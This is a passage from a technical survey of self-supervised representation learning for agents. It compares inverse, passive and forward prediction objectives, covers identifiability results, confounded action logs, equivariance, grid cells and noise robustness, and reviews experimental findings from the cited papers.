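Predicting the immediate reward as well doesn't help if the reward is the same in $s_0$ and $s_1$. The difference appears only after the agent has acted.

Rakelly and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car waiting at a traffic light. The car's cameras film the light, but its actions can't change the light's colour. Pressing the accelerator moves the car forward whether the light is red or green, so the action can be inferred from the change in view without knowing the colour. An encoder trained on inverse prediction may therefore discard the colour, and a policy that uses its features may drive through a red light. Predicting the immediate reward may not restore the colour, because the reward can be the same whether the car is waiting at red or at green. Multi-step inverse prediction, which repaired the encoder for the clock hand, doesn't restore it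 either, since no sequence of the car's actions affects the light.

Passive prediction can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the car gains reward for having its headlights on in the rain and loses reward for having them on in sunshine. The agent switches the headlights on and off itself, so the current view may not predict whether they will be on later, and an encoder trained on passive prediction may leave their state out of its representation.

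### Catching fruit

Both failures also occur in trained networks. Rakelly and colleagues used a video game in which the agent slides a paddle sideways to catch a piece of falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 transitions of random play and trained one encoder on each objective. They then froze each encoder and trained a reinforcement-learning agent on its features, with five random seeds each.

In a game where the agent catches fruit with a paddle, the agent doesn't control the fruit. With features from inverse prediction, it learned more slowly and finished with a lower score, and a decoder could recover the fruit's position only with a large error. In another version of the game, the paddle carries a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit, and a single action sets whether it is open. Features from passive prediction were about as good as guessing for telling whether the gripper was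 open, so the best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Features from forward prediction worked in both versions.

The experiment puts inverse prediction at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Rakelly and colleagues added a bottleneck that removed as much information as possible from the representation without making the action harder to predict. This is a fair way to test what the objective allows an encoder to discard, but an encoder without the bottleneck might have kept the fruit. The passive encoder lost the gripper even without a bottleneck.

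They also repeated the fruit game with data from an expert policy, whose moves depend on where the fruit is. Encoding the fruit's position could therefore help predict the action, as in the two-dot scene when a person steers one dot after another. The inverse features still did not represent the fruit reliably, presumably because the paddle's movement already identifies the action.

Forward prediction retains all predictable information, whether or not a task needs it. When Rakelly and colleagues filled the background with coloured circles that bounced around the screen, the forward features were still useful, but they warn that in a more complex scene a network of limited capacity might use its capacity to represent the background. They conjecture that no smaller representation would be enough for every possible policy.

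The guarantee for forward information also fails if the reward depends directly on the action. For example, a screen might show which of two buttons gives a reward, with the button chosen at random every second. The display is unpredictable and has no effect on what follows, so an encoder can drop it without losing forward information, but the agent needs it to choose the right button.

### Which features survive when space is short

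The sufficiency results concern encoders whose output is large enough to keep everything. An encoder with a small output has to leave something out, and Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, calculate what passive and forward prediction each select. Their encoder assigns a few numbers to each of a finite set of states, and linear predictors estimate the numbers for the next state. The passive version has one predictor, and the forward version has one for each action. As in SPR, no gradient reaches the target, and the predictors are optimal for the current encoder before each small update to it.

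Think of a feature as a number $\varphi(s)$ attached to each state. For some features, the average value after action $a$ is a fixed multiple of the current value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a] = \lambda_a\, \varphi(s_t)$$

The feature $\varphi$ is an eigenvector of the action's transition matrix, with eigenvalue $\lambda_a$. An eigenvalue near $+1$ or $-1$ makes the feature easy to predict. If the eigenvalue is zero, the feature's current value doesn't help predict its average next value.

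Khetarpal and colleagues prove that the best passive solution keeps the features for which the square of the mean eigenvalue is largest, while the best forward solution keeps those for which the mean of the squared eigenvalues is largest. The difference between the two scores is the variance of the eigenvalue across actions:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a^2]}_{\text{forward}} = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a])^2}_{\text{passive}} + \mathrm{Var}_a(\lambda_a)$$

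Suppose a room has two lamps, and each lamp's feature is $+1$ when the lamp is on and $-1$ when it is off. The agent has two equally likely actions. One flips the first lamp, which multiplies its feature by $-1$, and the other leaves it alone, which multiplies its feature by $+1$. Whatever the agent does, the second lamp stays as it is with probability 0.8 and changes with probability 0.2, so its feature has eigenvalue $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

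| Lamp | Eigenvalues for the two actions | Passive score | Forward score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched by the agent | $+1$ and $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drifting by itself | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

A feature with the same value in every state scores 1 under both objectives but carries no information. If the encoder has room for one more feature, the passive objective selects the drifting lamp and the forward objective selects the lamp that the agent controls.

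Passive prediction can keep a controllable feature if the effects of different actions don't cancel out on average. For example, if only one of ten equally likely actions flipped the lamp, the lamp's mean eigenvalue would be 0.8 and its passive score 0.64, which is higher than the drifting lamp's score.

Part of this loss remains however long the predictor is trained. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that a predictor that doesn't receive the action has a minimum average error when predicting what a given action would do. This minimum equals the mutual information between the action and the outcome, which is one bit per step for the lamp that the agent switches and zero for the drifting lamp.

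The eigenvalue result depends on strong assumptions. The features must be uncorrelated and of equal size at the start of training, all states must be equally common, and the transition matrices of all actions must have the same eigenvectors. The policy must choose all actions equally often, though Khetarpal and colleagues say that any policy that ignores the state would do. The transitions must also be symmetric, meaning that an action takes the agent from $x$ to $y$ as often as from $y$ to $x$. Flipping a lamp satisfies this, but most ordinary movement, such as stepping to the right, does not. The theorem also identifies the best solution but does not prove that training reaches it.

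The experiments relax these assumptions. In Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and objects to remember, Khetarpal and colleagues added each prediction loss to an agent learning from reward. Forward prediction did better than passive prediction on three of the four tasks and equally well on the fourth. On three simple control problems, with a different learning algorithm, forward prediction did better at balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, and equally well at swinging up a two-link arm. These comparisons used ten seeds.

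They also tried an objective that scores only the variance, which would keep the switched lamp and rank the drifting one last. It did badly on all four Minigrid tasks, partly because an agent also has to know how good its situation is, which can depend on things it doesn't control. Another reason is that training became adversarial with nonlinear predictors, minimising the forward loss while maximising the passive one.

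On small random problems with ten states and four features, passive and forward features were about equally good for estimating the value of a state, with squared errors of 6.32 and 6.48. Forward features were better for estimating the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average, with an error of 0.61 against 0.76 for passive features. Variance-only features did best on the advantage, at 0.43, but their error on the value of a state was more than a thousand times larger than that of the others. When Khetarpal and colleagues perturbed the policy that gathered the data, the forward features changed least of the three in 76% to 91% of the runs.

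### When training recovers the true state

A sufficient representation can still store the state in a scrambled form. Identifiability is the stronger guarantee that every encoder minimising the loss recovers the true state, up to a known ambiguity such as a rotation.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove such a result for a world made of $N$ independent variables. Each follows a Gaussian distribution and drifts at random:

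$$z' = \rho\, z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;\eta, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

Here $z$ is the true state and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. An unknown function converts the state into an observation. The encoder's $N$ outputs must jointly follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and training minimizes the average squared distance between its output vectors for successive observations. The smallest achievable value is $2(1-\rho)N$, and an encoder reaches it only if its output is a rotation or reflection of the true state.

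A feature is harder to predict when it is a nonlinear function of the true state. Klindt and colleagues split each output of the encoder into a part that is linear in the true state, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one moment to the next, the linear part has correlation $\rho$, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$ these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73, so any nonlinear distortion lowers the overall correlation and raises the loss. They checked their proofs in the Lean proof assistant, taking some standard lemmas as given. They also prove that among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this property.

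A rotation preserves distances, so a planner that minimises the distance to a goal finds the same plan in the learned representation as with the true state.

The theorem doesn't involve actions, but it is consistent with the failures of passive prediction because every variable in the world it describes persists, so its present value always helps to predict its future value. The switched lamp doesn't persist in this way when the agent acts at random. For an encoder whose loss exceeds the minimum by $\delta$, the bound on the recovery error grows with $\delta / (2\rho(1-\rho))$, which goes to infinity as $\rho$ approaches zero.

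In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from the learned representation recovered more than 99.9% of the variation in the true state, with up to 2,048 variables. For Reacher, the $R^2$ reached 0.95 when Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the random process in the theorem. When the pictures came from recorded episodes of a trained agent, the overall $R^2$ never rose above 0.5. Those recordings break several assumptions, since the angles aren't Gaussian, the joints move at different rates, and an angle wraps around after a full turn, so the experiment can't show which violation lowered the $R^2$. Klindt and colleagues recommend gathering data with something close to a random walk.

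The remaining rotation matters if someone wants to change one thing at a time. Suppose a household robot has to slide a cup without moving a knife. If one learned variable mixes the positions of both, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSReg* that rotating a Gaussian cloud leaves its distribution unchanged, so no test of the representation's distribution can detect the mixing. Their method, which needs neither actions nor labels, chooses the rotation that gives the fewest dependencies of the observation on the learned variables. They prove that this separates the variables, up to their order and sign, as long as no two of them affect exactly the same parts of the observation and no dependencies cancel.

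Actions can also help separate the variables that make up a state. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, consider a state of $d$ variables, each of which depends on some of the previous variables, the action and independent noise. Their training objective rewards accurate prediction and a representation with high entropy. They prove that it recovers each variable separately, up to the order of the variables and an invertible change of scale for each, if the observation loses no information and there are $2d + 1$ actions with sufficiently different effects.

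More exactly, the theorem looks at the slope and curvature of the log-probability of each variable's next value, and requires the changes in these from one action to another to form an invertible matrix. If no action affects a variable, its entries are all zero and the matrix can't be invertible, so the theorem doesn't cover the colour of a traffic light or the random dot in the two-dot scene. With Gaussian noise, an action that shifts only a variable's average doesn't change the curvature, so actions must also alter how noisy each variable is. Few robot commands do this in any obvious way.

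In simulations by Liu and colleagues, recovery of the true variables worsened gradually when the theorem's conditions were not fully met. They measured recovery by correlating each learned variable with its best match among the true ones. The average correlation rose from 0.857 with five distinct actions to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven actions for five variables, the smallest system they report. Recovery was also worse when actions could change only the averages or only the noise. Hiding part of the observation lowered the score more, from 0.958 to 0.531.

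Tests on images show that features can store the state without separating its variables. On a task from OGBench, a set of simulated control problems, a nonlinear probe recovered the state from PLDM's features with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but the score for individual variables was only 0.485.

### What a log of actions leaves open

Since forward information is the sum of the passive and inverse parts, it is tempting to train a passive predictor and an inverse network separately and then combine them. Some robot systems, called world-action models, do this by predicting the next images and then inferring the action that leads to them. Let $h$ be everything the robot has recorded so far and $y$ the outcome. Yu shows that with perfect training, this procedure reproduces the policy that gathered the data:

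$$\sum_y p(y \mid h)\; p(a \mid h, y) = p(a \mid h)$$

The system copies its demonstrators, including their mistakes, unless it takes a further step such as ranking the predicted futures. It may still learn from fewer examples than a system that copies actions directly. The inverse network also reflects the demonstrators' habits. If either of two buttons turns on a lamp and the operator pressed the left one nine times out of ten, the correct inverse prediction when the lamp comes on is the left button with probability 0.9. An operator with different habits would change that probability, even though the buttons work the same way.

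The same two networks can instead yield a forward model. Zhu points out that, by the chain rule, the product of their predictions divided by $p(a \mid h)$ is $p(y \mid h, a)$. A planner can use this model to compare actions, and may then do better than the demonstrators. But the division is undefined for an action the demonstrators never took. Training a forward predictor directly has the same problem, because two environments that differ only in the effect of an untried action produce identical logs.

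Actions that hardly vary cause a milder form of the same trouble, which Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, calculate exactly. They add actions to the Gaussian world:

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t$$

Here $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ describes the effect of the action, and $\xi_t$ is noise. They prove that training recovers the state, $A$ and $B$ up to one common rotation, under two conditions. One concerns how much of the next state is predictable. If 90% of the variance is explained in the most predictable direction, more than $0.9^2$, or 81%, must be explained in the least predictable one. Variance explained by the action counts, so a variable determined only by the agent's actions can satisfy this condition, which it can't in the theorem without actions.

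The other condition is that the action must vary even when the state is the same. Suppose a car's next offset from the centre of the lane equals its current offset plus the steering action, so $A = 1$ and $B = 1$. If the driver always corrects exactly half the offset, the offset halves at every step. A model with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$ fits this driving data perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that the car drifts back to the centre by itself and that steering has no effect.

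A little randomness in the driver's actions is enough to determine $A$ and $B$ in principle, but only weakly. If the random part has variance $\sigma^2$, Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose error is $1/\sigma^2$ times larger on freely varied actions than on the logged ones, or 100 times larger when $\sigma = 0.1$. Training permits this error but does not necessarily produce it. In their simulations with $\sigma = 0$, though, trained models predicted the logged behaviour accurately and were far off for other actions. A planner that used these models chose action sequences that ended far from the predicted outcome. As $\sigma$ grew, this planning error almost vanished.

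Even when a log contains varied actions, hidden causes can mislead a forward model trained on it. Suppose a driver brakes whenever a siren sounds, and an ambulance then comes into view. The car records video and pedal positions but no sound. In the log, an ambulance follows every time the driver brakes and never otherwise, so the model predicts that braking brings an ambulance. The siren is a confounder, because it influences both the action and the outcome. Both braking and not braking occur often in this log, and more driving of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. Yu proves more generally that two environments can produce the same log and still differ in what would happen if someone set the action independently.

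Yu treats a forward prediction as the effect of an action only if every action under consideration sometimes occurs in the log in the same circumstances, and nothing outside the record influences both the choice of action and the outcome. An agent that chooses its actions from its own recorded observations, with some randomness, meets the second requirement. A human demonstrator may not, because they can hear sounds or look around corners that the camera doesn't capture. The earlier conclusion that a learner can use somebody else's commands as well as its own still holds, provided that the record includes whatever guided those commands and also affected the outcome.

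Otherwise the learner has to try actions itself. Yu describes a set of environments, each with a single decision between two actions, and any method that learns only from the log must do worse than the best policy in at least one of them. In each environment, one informative trial in which the learner sets the action itself is enough to find the best action.

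## What the learned features encode

The theorems above concern which situations an encoder may merge, and we can infer little from them about how a trained network arranges the information it keeps. Researchers have reported several kinds of structure in networks that learn from the effects of actions, with much better evidence for some than for others.

### Regular responses to actions

Suppose an action $a$ turns the observation $x_1$ into $x_2$. Ghaemi and two colleagues define the relevant property in *seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025). An encoder $f$ is equivariant if every action has its own map $u_a$ on representations such that

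$$f(x_2) = u_a(f(x_1))$$

The same map $u_a$ has to work from every starting observation. If turning an object by 30 degrees always moves its representation 30 degrees around a circle, the encoder is equivariant to turning. Invariance is the special case in which $u_a$ changes nothing, so that $f(x_2) = f(x_1)$. A program that only recognises chairs can be invariant to rotation, but a robot that must grasp a chair by its back needs to know which way the chair is facing.

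Exact equivariance makes actions compose. Let $a$ lead from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and let $b$ lead from there to $x_3$. Applying the definition twice gives

$$f(x_3) = u_b(f(x_2)) = u_b(u_a(f(x_1)))$$

A planner can therefore find the representation of the final observation by chaining the two maps, without seeing $x_2$. For example, chaining the maps for turns of 30 and 60 degrees gives the map for a 90-degree turn. If $b$ undoes $a$, applying $u_b$ after $u_a$ restores the original representation. When the maps are only approximate, their errors accumulate along the chain.

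Forward prediction trains for equivariance directly. The predictor's output for a given action serves as $u_a$, so a model with zero forward error is exactly equivariant on the transitions it was trained on. But equivariance alone is a weak property, since even a collapsed encoder, which is invariant to everything, has it. The clock-hand code that kept only the remainder after division by three is also equivariant. A move forward always adds one to it modulo three, so any sequence of moves composes perfectly, but 12 and 6 get the same code. Equivariance is useful when the features also keep different states apart and the maps are simple enough to learn.

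Ghaemi and colleagues tested what the actions contribute, using rendered images of three-dimensional objects seen from different angles. The action is the rotation between one view and the next. An encoder represents each view, and a small transformer combines three views and the rotations between them into a summary. From the summary and the next rotation, a predictor estimates the representation of the next view. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the target, as in SPR. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and fitted a regression that recovers the rotation between two views from their representations. They also trained a linear classifier on the summary to name the object's category. They then withheld the rotations from one or both of the networks that use them:

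| Networks that receive the rotations | Rotation, $R^2$ | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer and predictor | 0.71 | 87.4% |
| Predictor only | 0.53 | 86.3% |
| Transformer only | 0.37 | 87.2% |
| Neither | 0.29 | 87.4% |

The rotations strongly affected how well the features encoded an object's orientation, especially when the predictor received them, but did not affect how well the features encoded its category. Several views of an object are apparently enough to classify it, even if the network has no information about how the views are related.

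Methods that learn from pairs of altered images usually have to trade accuracy in predicting transformations against accuracy in classifying images by category. ContextSSL, which has a special loss for predicting transformations, reached 0.74 on rotation but 80.4% on category, while BYOL reached 0.12 and 82.9%. The category comparison favors seq-JEPA because its summary combined five views at test time, while the other methods classified from one. A version of seq-JEPA trained and tested with single views scored 84.1% on category, within the range of the other methods, and 0.65 on rotation.

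An $R^2$ of 0.71 means that the features contain much of the information about the rotation, but this doesn't establish equivariance. The regression doesn't test whether a given rotation changes the features by the same map from every starting view, or whether these maps compose. Ghaemi and colleagues also had the model predict the total rotation over a sequence. It did this well, and almost as well without the images, but failed without the actions, so the result mostly reflects its ability to add up actions.

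Actions also improved category accuracy when each observation showed only part of a scene. In another experiment, the network received a photograph as a series of small patches, and each action was the distance and direction of the jump from one patch to the next. Withholding the actions lowered the $R^2$ for position from 0.80 to 0.38 and category accuracy from 83.4% to 70.5%. The network presumably needs the location of each patch before it can interpret the whole photograph.

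### Maps of space

From Philipona and colleagues' count of dimensions, an agent can learn how many ways there are to move, but not which places are close together. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, tested whether a network would learn this just by being trained to predict. Their agent has a fixed base and a movable sensor. The network predicts the next sensation from the current sensation, the current motor state and the next motor state. A shared subnetwork first converts each motor state into three numbers, which are the representation they studied. The loss is the squared error of the predicted sensation, so it has no term for position.

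In the more realistic of two simulations, a three-segment arm moved a 16-by-16-pixel camera around a room full of random objects. The researchers varied only when the room moved, and repeated each condition 50 times. When the room jumped during every arm movement, accurate prediction was impossible and the network learned at best a rough map of camera positions. When the room never moved, nearby camera positions got similar representations, and arm postures that put the camera in the same place got nearly identical ones, but the distances were distorted. When the room stayed still during each movement and shifted between movements, the distances were also accurate, apart from a stretch or slant of the whole map.

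Shifting the room helps because it repeats the same change of view in different parts of the arm's range. Suppose the camera slides ten centimetres to the right past a lamp. After the room shifts, the arm needs a different starting posture and different joint movements to reproduce the same views, but the camera still slides ten centimetres to the right. The network can predict both cases with one rule if it represents them as the same displacement. Shifting the room is equivalent to shifting the agent's base the other way, so an animal would collect this kind of data by looking around, taking a step and looking around again.

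The walls caused the rough map that appeared when the room kept jumping, because a camera at the far right of the arm's reach never gets the view from the far left of the room. When the room never moved, the network could give two places that looked alike the same representation, which distorted the map. The camera also moved only in a plane and never turned. Because the network builds its map from motor states, the map encodes the sensor's position relative to the agent's body but not the positions of objects.

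Brains have cells that seem to hold coordinates of a more general kind. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when an animal is in one or a few particular spots. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review 20 years of work on why such cells exist. They conclude that grid cells serve path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. In several models this takes the form of an equivariance condition with one matrix per movement:

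$$g(x + \Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\, g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ lists the cells' firing rates at position $x$, and the matrix $W(\Delta x)$ must be right wherever the animal starts.

Grid cells come in groups called modules, whose members share one lattice but are shifted relative to one another. Like the remainder code for the clock, a single module is easy to update after a step but ambiguous about position. For the clock, storing the remainder after division by four as well as by three removes the ambiguity, because each of the twelve hours has a different pair of remainders, and a step forward still adds one to each remainder. Modules with different spacings can together identify a position in the same way.

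In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units on their own, and others followed. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that these units came from the modellers' choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to convert a sequence of velocities into a position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to estimate position to within ten centimetres, but few developed even one unit that passed a lenient test for a grid.

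Whether grids appeared depended on how the networks had to represent position in their outputs. Networks trained to output coordinates developed no grids, and neither did networks whose outputs imitated place cells with a simple bump of activity around one spot. Grids appeared when each output had a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack, and only for a narrow range of shapes. The width of the bump also set the spacing of the grid, so the model did not predict the spacing. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the size and number of the bumps, as in real place cells, the grids disappeared, though the networks estimated position just as well.

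Dorrell and Whittington don't think the sensitivity to settings is fatal, since the brain could use the settings that work, but they agree that the inhibitory ring is a serious problem. In their view, grids emerge when a network must path-integrate, distinguish as many positions as possible with a nonlinear decoder, and keep its activity low and nonnegative. They developed one of the theories that combine these requirements, so their review also defends their own position. But Schaeffer and others later obtained several modules at once from a network trained with a similar combination, which narrows the disagreement. In ordinary recurrent networks, units with striped activity do the path integration and the network can manage without its grid-like units, which is a reason not to read too much into the grid-like ones.

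All of Schaeffer and colleagues' networks were trained with the true position as a target, so they are weak evidence about what prediction without labels produces. A theory by Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, also reviewed by Dorrell and Whittington, is closer to that case. It treats grid cells as eigenvectors of the matrix of an animal's habitual transitions from place to place. By Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem, passive prediction selects features of the same mathematical kind. These eigenvectors repeat periodically across a room, but many form bands or blobs instead of hexagons, and each module has only two cells. A network can therefore encode position well without any units that look like grid cells, so probing for position is a better test than looking for such units.

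### The agent's own body

Distinguishing the agent from the rest of the image is useful because a policy first has to learn to move its own body. Earlier systems did this with a mask of the robot, taken from the simulator, a separate segmentation model or the robot's design files. *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) learns the distinction through prediction instead.

The encoder turns a few recent frames into features and splits them into a large scene part and a small agent part. A recurrent network takes the agent part and the planned actions and predicts the agent part some steps later. A decoder must then reconstruct the later frame from the predicted agent part and the old scene part. Because the old scene part doesn't include later changes, the agent part must carry them. It has room only for what the actions predict best, which is mostly the agent's own movement.

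Actions rather than appearance therefore determine what counts as the agent. When a simulated robot picks up a hammer, the hammer moves exactly as the gripper does, and the predicted frames show it moving with the arm. When the robot pulls a door open, the predicted frames show the arm moving and the door staying mostly still. Nunes and colleagues say this is because the door's movement has no consistent relation to the robot's from one episode to the next. If that is right, a door that always followed the arm in the same way would also count as part of the agent.

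They added this loss to two reinforcement-learning algorithms to see whether the agents would need less experience. With DrQ-v2, which learns without a world model, it improved learning on 21 of 26 simulated tasks and worsened it on none, often greatly reducing the steps needed to solve the task. With TD-MPC2, which plans with a world model, it improved learning on 8 of 10 tasks and left the other two about the same. The DrQ-v2 version also did better overall than SEAR, which gets a perfect mask of the robot from the simulator. Its lead was larger on tasks that require a tool, which fits the explanation because a mask of the robot doesn't include a tool such as a hammer.

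Part of the gain could come simply from reconstructing images, since DrQ-v2's encoder otherwise learns only from reward. The split itself may also matter, since enlarging the agent part made learning worse on the door-opening task, possibly because the recurrent network then had the capacity to predict other things. The method also needed a period of random movement at the start of training, because an agent already pursuing reward moves in too few ways to learn how its body looks in motion. The loss still requires reconstructing every pixel and adds computing time to each step.

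### Objects

Random movement is much less useful for learning about objects, because an agent that moves at random seldom touches any. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated room, ten metres square, with one or two simple solids such as cones and cylinders. The agent can move, turn, and push or twist any object that is in view and within two metres. One network learns inverse prediction. Another, called the self-model, learns to predict how large the first network's errors will be after each possible action, and the agent prefers actions with large predicted errors.

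At first the agent mostly moved around, and the inverse network's error fell as it learned to recognise the effects of that movement. The error then rose again because the agent had started to seek out objects, which were harder to predict. By the end, an object was within reach in about 60% of frames, compared with less than 1% for an agent that acted at random. With two objects in the room and a long enough planning horizon, the agent also learned to bring them together.

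Haber and colleagues then measured how well simple models could locate and identify objects from the networks' features. They compared the curious agent with an agent that learned inverse prediction from random actions, and with one whose encoder kept its random starting weights and whose actions were also random:

| | Untrained encoder, random actions | Inverse prediction, random actions | Inverse prediction, curious actions |
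|---|---|---|---|
| Error in locating the object (pixels) | 15.0 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Correct choice among 16 shapes | 13.0% | 12.3% | 28.5% |

With inverse prediction, the encoder learned to represent where objects are even when the agent acted at random, but its features identified their shapes no better than an untrained network's. When the agent sought out objects, shape recognition accuracy rose to 28.5%, and to 39.7% when it trained with two objects, compared with about 6% for guessing.

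Inverse prediction may not account for all of the shape recognition, because the researchers used whichever layer of either network worked best, and the self-model was learning from the same experience. An agent with curious actions and an untrained inverse encoder still identified 22.0% of the shapes, probably because of its self-model. Even the best agent misidentified shapes more than half the time, although its world contained only sixteen.

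### What goes missing

Action-effect objectives do not reliably determine whether the encoder records certain features, including appearance. If appearance never changes, the forward loss is about the same whether or not the encoder records it, so that depends on the other terms in the objective. In LeWorldModel, for example, the encoder could satisfy the Gaussian term by recording wallpaper.

Appearance that changes without the network being told is a different matter, because it is hard to predict. Ghaemi and colleagues trained seq-JEPA on small photographs altered by cropping, colour changes and blurring, and varied which of these alterations the network received as actions. They then measured how well the features recorded each kind of alteration, again as an $R^2$:

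| Alterations given as actions | Crop | Colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Crop | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Colour | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Blur | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The features retained colour and blur well only when the network received them as actions. They retained the position of the crop in every case, perhaps because it determines which part of the photograph is visible. A robot whose recorded actions never change an object's colour is like the network that received only crops as actions, if the lighting varies. Its features may be nearly useless for sorting fruit by ripeness.

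In these experiments, how well the features encode category depends little on the actions. The five networks in the table classified the photographs with 57% to 60% accuracy, slightly below the 62% of BYOL, which uses no actions.

The learned features may also omit events outside the agent's control. The encoder of Ivashkov and colleagues dropped the random dot, and Ego-Foresight's predicted frames show moving objects roughly where they were. In Ego-Foresight, this affects only the forecast, because the scene features still encode the objects' current positions.

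### When the same scene looks slightly different

Bisimulation defines which differences between states a good encoder should ignore. Two states are bisimilar if they bring the same reward and every action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. A clear photograph and a grainy one of the same table are bisimilar, because whatever the robot does next has the same consequences. A red light and a green one are not bisimilar if crossing on red brings a penalty, even though the car can't change the light. Without rewards, treating all states as equal would satisfy the definition, so it needs another way to distinguish them.

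Forward prediction from clean recordings doesn't teach a network that grain is irrelevant, because it never sees any. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, measured the consequences for LeWorldModel. Their diagnostic, ACPC, takes a recorded history and a copy with visual noise, and runs the model forward from both with the same actions. If $\hat z_k$ and $\tilde z_k$ are the two predictions after $k$ steps, then

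$$\mathrm{ACPC} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \lVert \hat z_k - \tilde z_k \rVert^2}$$

with $H = 8$ in most of their tests. By the triangle inequality, the noise can't change the model's prediction error by more than this amount. A low value doesn't make the predictions accurate, because both could be wrong in the same way.

On Push-T, the researchers measured how far noise spread the representations of one history and divided this by the distance from that history to its nearest neighbour among the other clean histories. The median ratio was 1.41 in the encoder's output and 1.86 after eight predicted steps. Noise therefore typically spread a history's representations farther than the distance to the nearest different history, and prediction made this worse. Noise also reduced planning success by 75 percentage points on Push-T, 41 on Reacher, 26 on TwoRoom and 22 on Cube, even though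 the goal image stayed clean.

Training on noisy pictures undid most of the damage. On Push-T the two ratios fell to 0.10 and 0.19, and planning recovered on all four tasks, though the amount of training noise required varied by task. On Reacher, success on clean pictures also rose, from 59% to between 76% and 82%, so greater robustness can't fully explain the recovery there.

A model can easily become stable under noise by collapsing, so An and colleagues also check that different states stay apart. When they removed the Gaussian term from LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, the model became the least sensitive to noise of all the versions they compared, but its planning success dropped to 33%. The check exposed the collapse, with the share of different states that remained distinguishable falling from about 97% to 7%. Choosing the pairs of states to compare requires the true state of the environment,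 so the check is easier to run in a simulator than on a real robot.

The two measures together also worked for image changes that the models had not trained on. An and colleagues compared models trained with and without noise on blurred and low-resolution pictures. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the measures matched whether the training had improved planning by at least five points. In the other two, planning improved by four points. Training with noise still relies on a person deciding in advance that noise doesn't matter. Training a model to ignore colour in the same way would help a robot that stacks boxes but harm one that sorts fruit.

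## Transfer to recognising objects and scenes

Features learned from the effects of movement could be useless for recognition, because telling a kitchen from a bathroom or a cup from a bowl takes no action, and the categories come from people rather than from anything an agent can do. But these features could also help. To work out how a camera moved between two pictures of a street, a network has to find the same window or kerb in both, which may teach it something about what windows and kerbs look like.

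### Predicting how a car moved

A year before the poking robot, *Learning to See by Moving* (Agrawal, Carreira and Malik, 2015) tested this on pictures of real streets. The network received two pictures and predicted how the camera had moved between them, which is inverse prediction with the camera's movement as the action. Two copies of an encoder with the same weights processed one picture each. A second network, discarded after training, combined their features to make the prediction.

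The pictures were about 20,500 video frames from KITTI, a set of recordings from a car with position sensors. The frames in a pair were at most seven apart. Three numbers described the movement between them (forward, sideways and turning), and the researchers divided each into 20 ranges, so the network only had to pick the right range. For comparison, they trained an encoder on the same frames for slowness, giving frames close in time similar features and ignoring the camera's movement. They also trained networks of the same design to classify 20,000, 100,000 or a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

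The main test was SUN, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer, with 20 labelled pictures per kind. Guessing would give 0.25%. Accuracy in per cent:

| Pretraining | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera movement, 20,500 frames | 7.9 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Slowness, same frames | 8.2 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
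| Labels, 20,000 photographs | 8.7 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Labels, a million photographs | 11.8 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.8 | 33.3 |

At layer 5, the network trained on camera movement scored 12.4%, about the same as the 12.5% scored by the network trained on a similar number of labelled photographs. Its training pictures were much less varied, because the car filmed mostly roads, buildings and other cars. But both scores are low. Neither network improved after its second layer, while the network trained on a million labels kept improving and reached 33.3%. GIST, a hand-designed scene descriptor, scored 11.6%, and another hand-designed method scored 16.0%. The comparison doesn't include a network with random weights, so we can't tell how much of the 12.4% came from pretraining.

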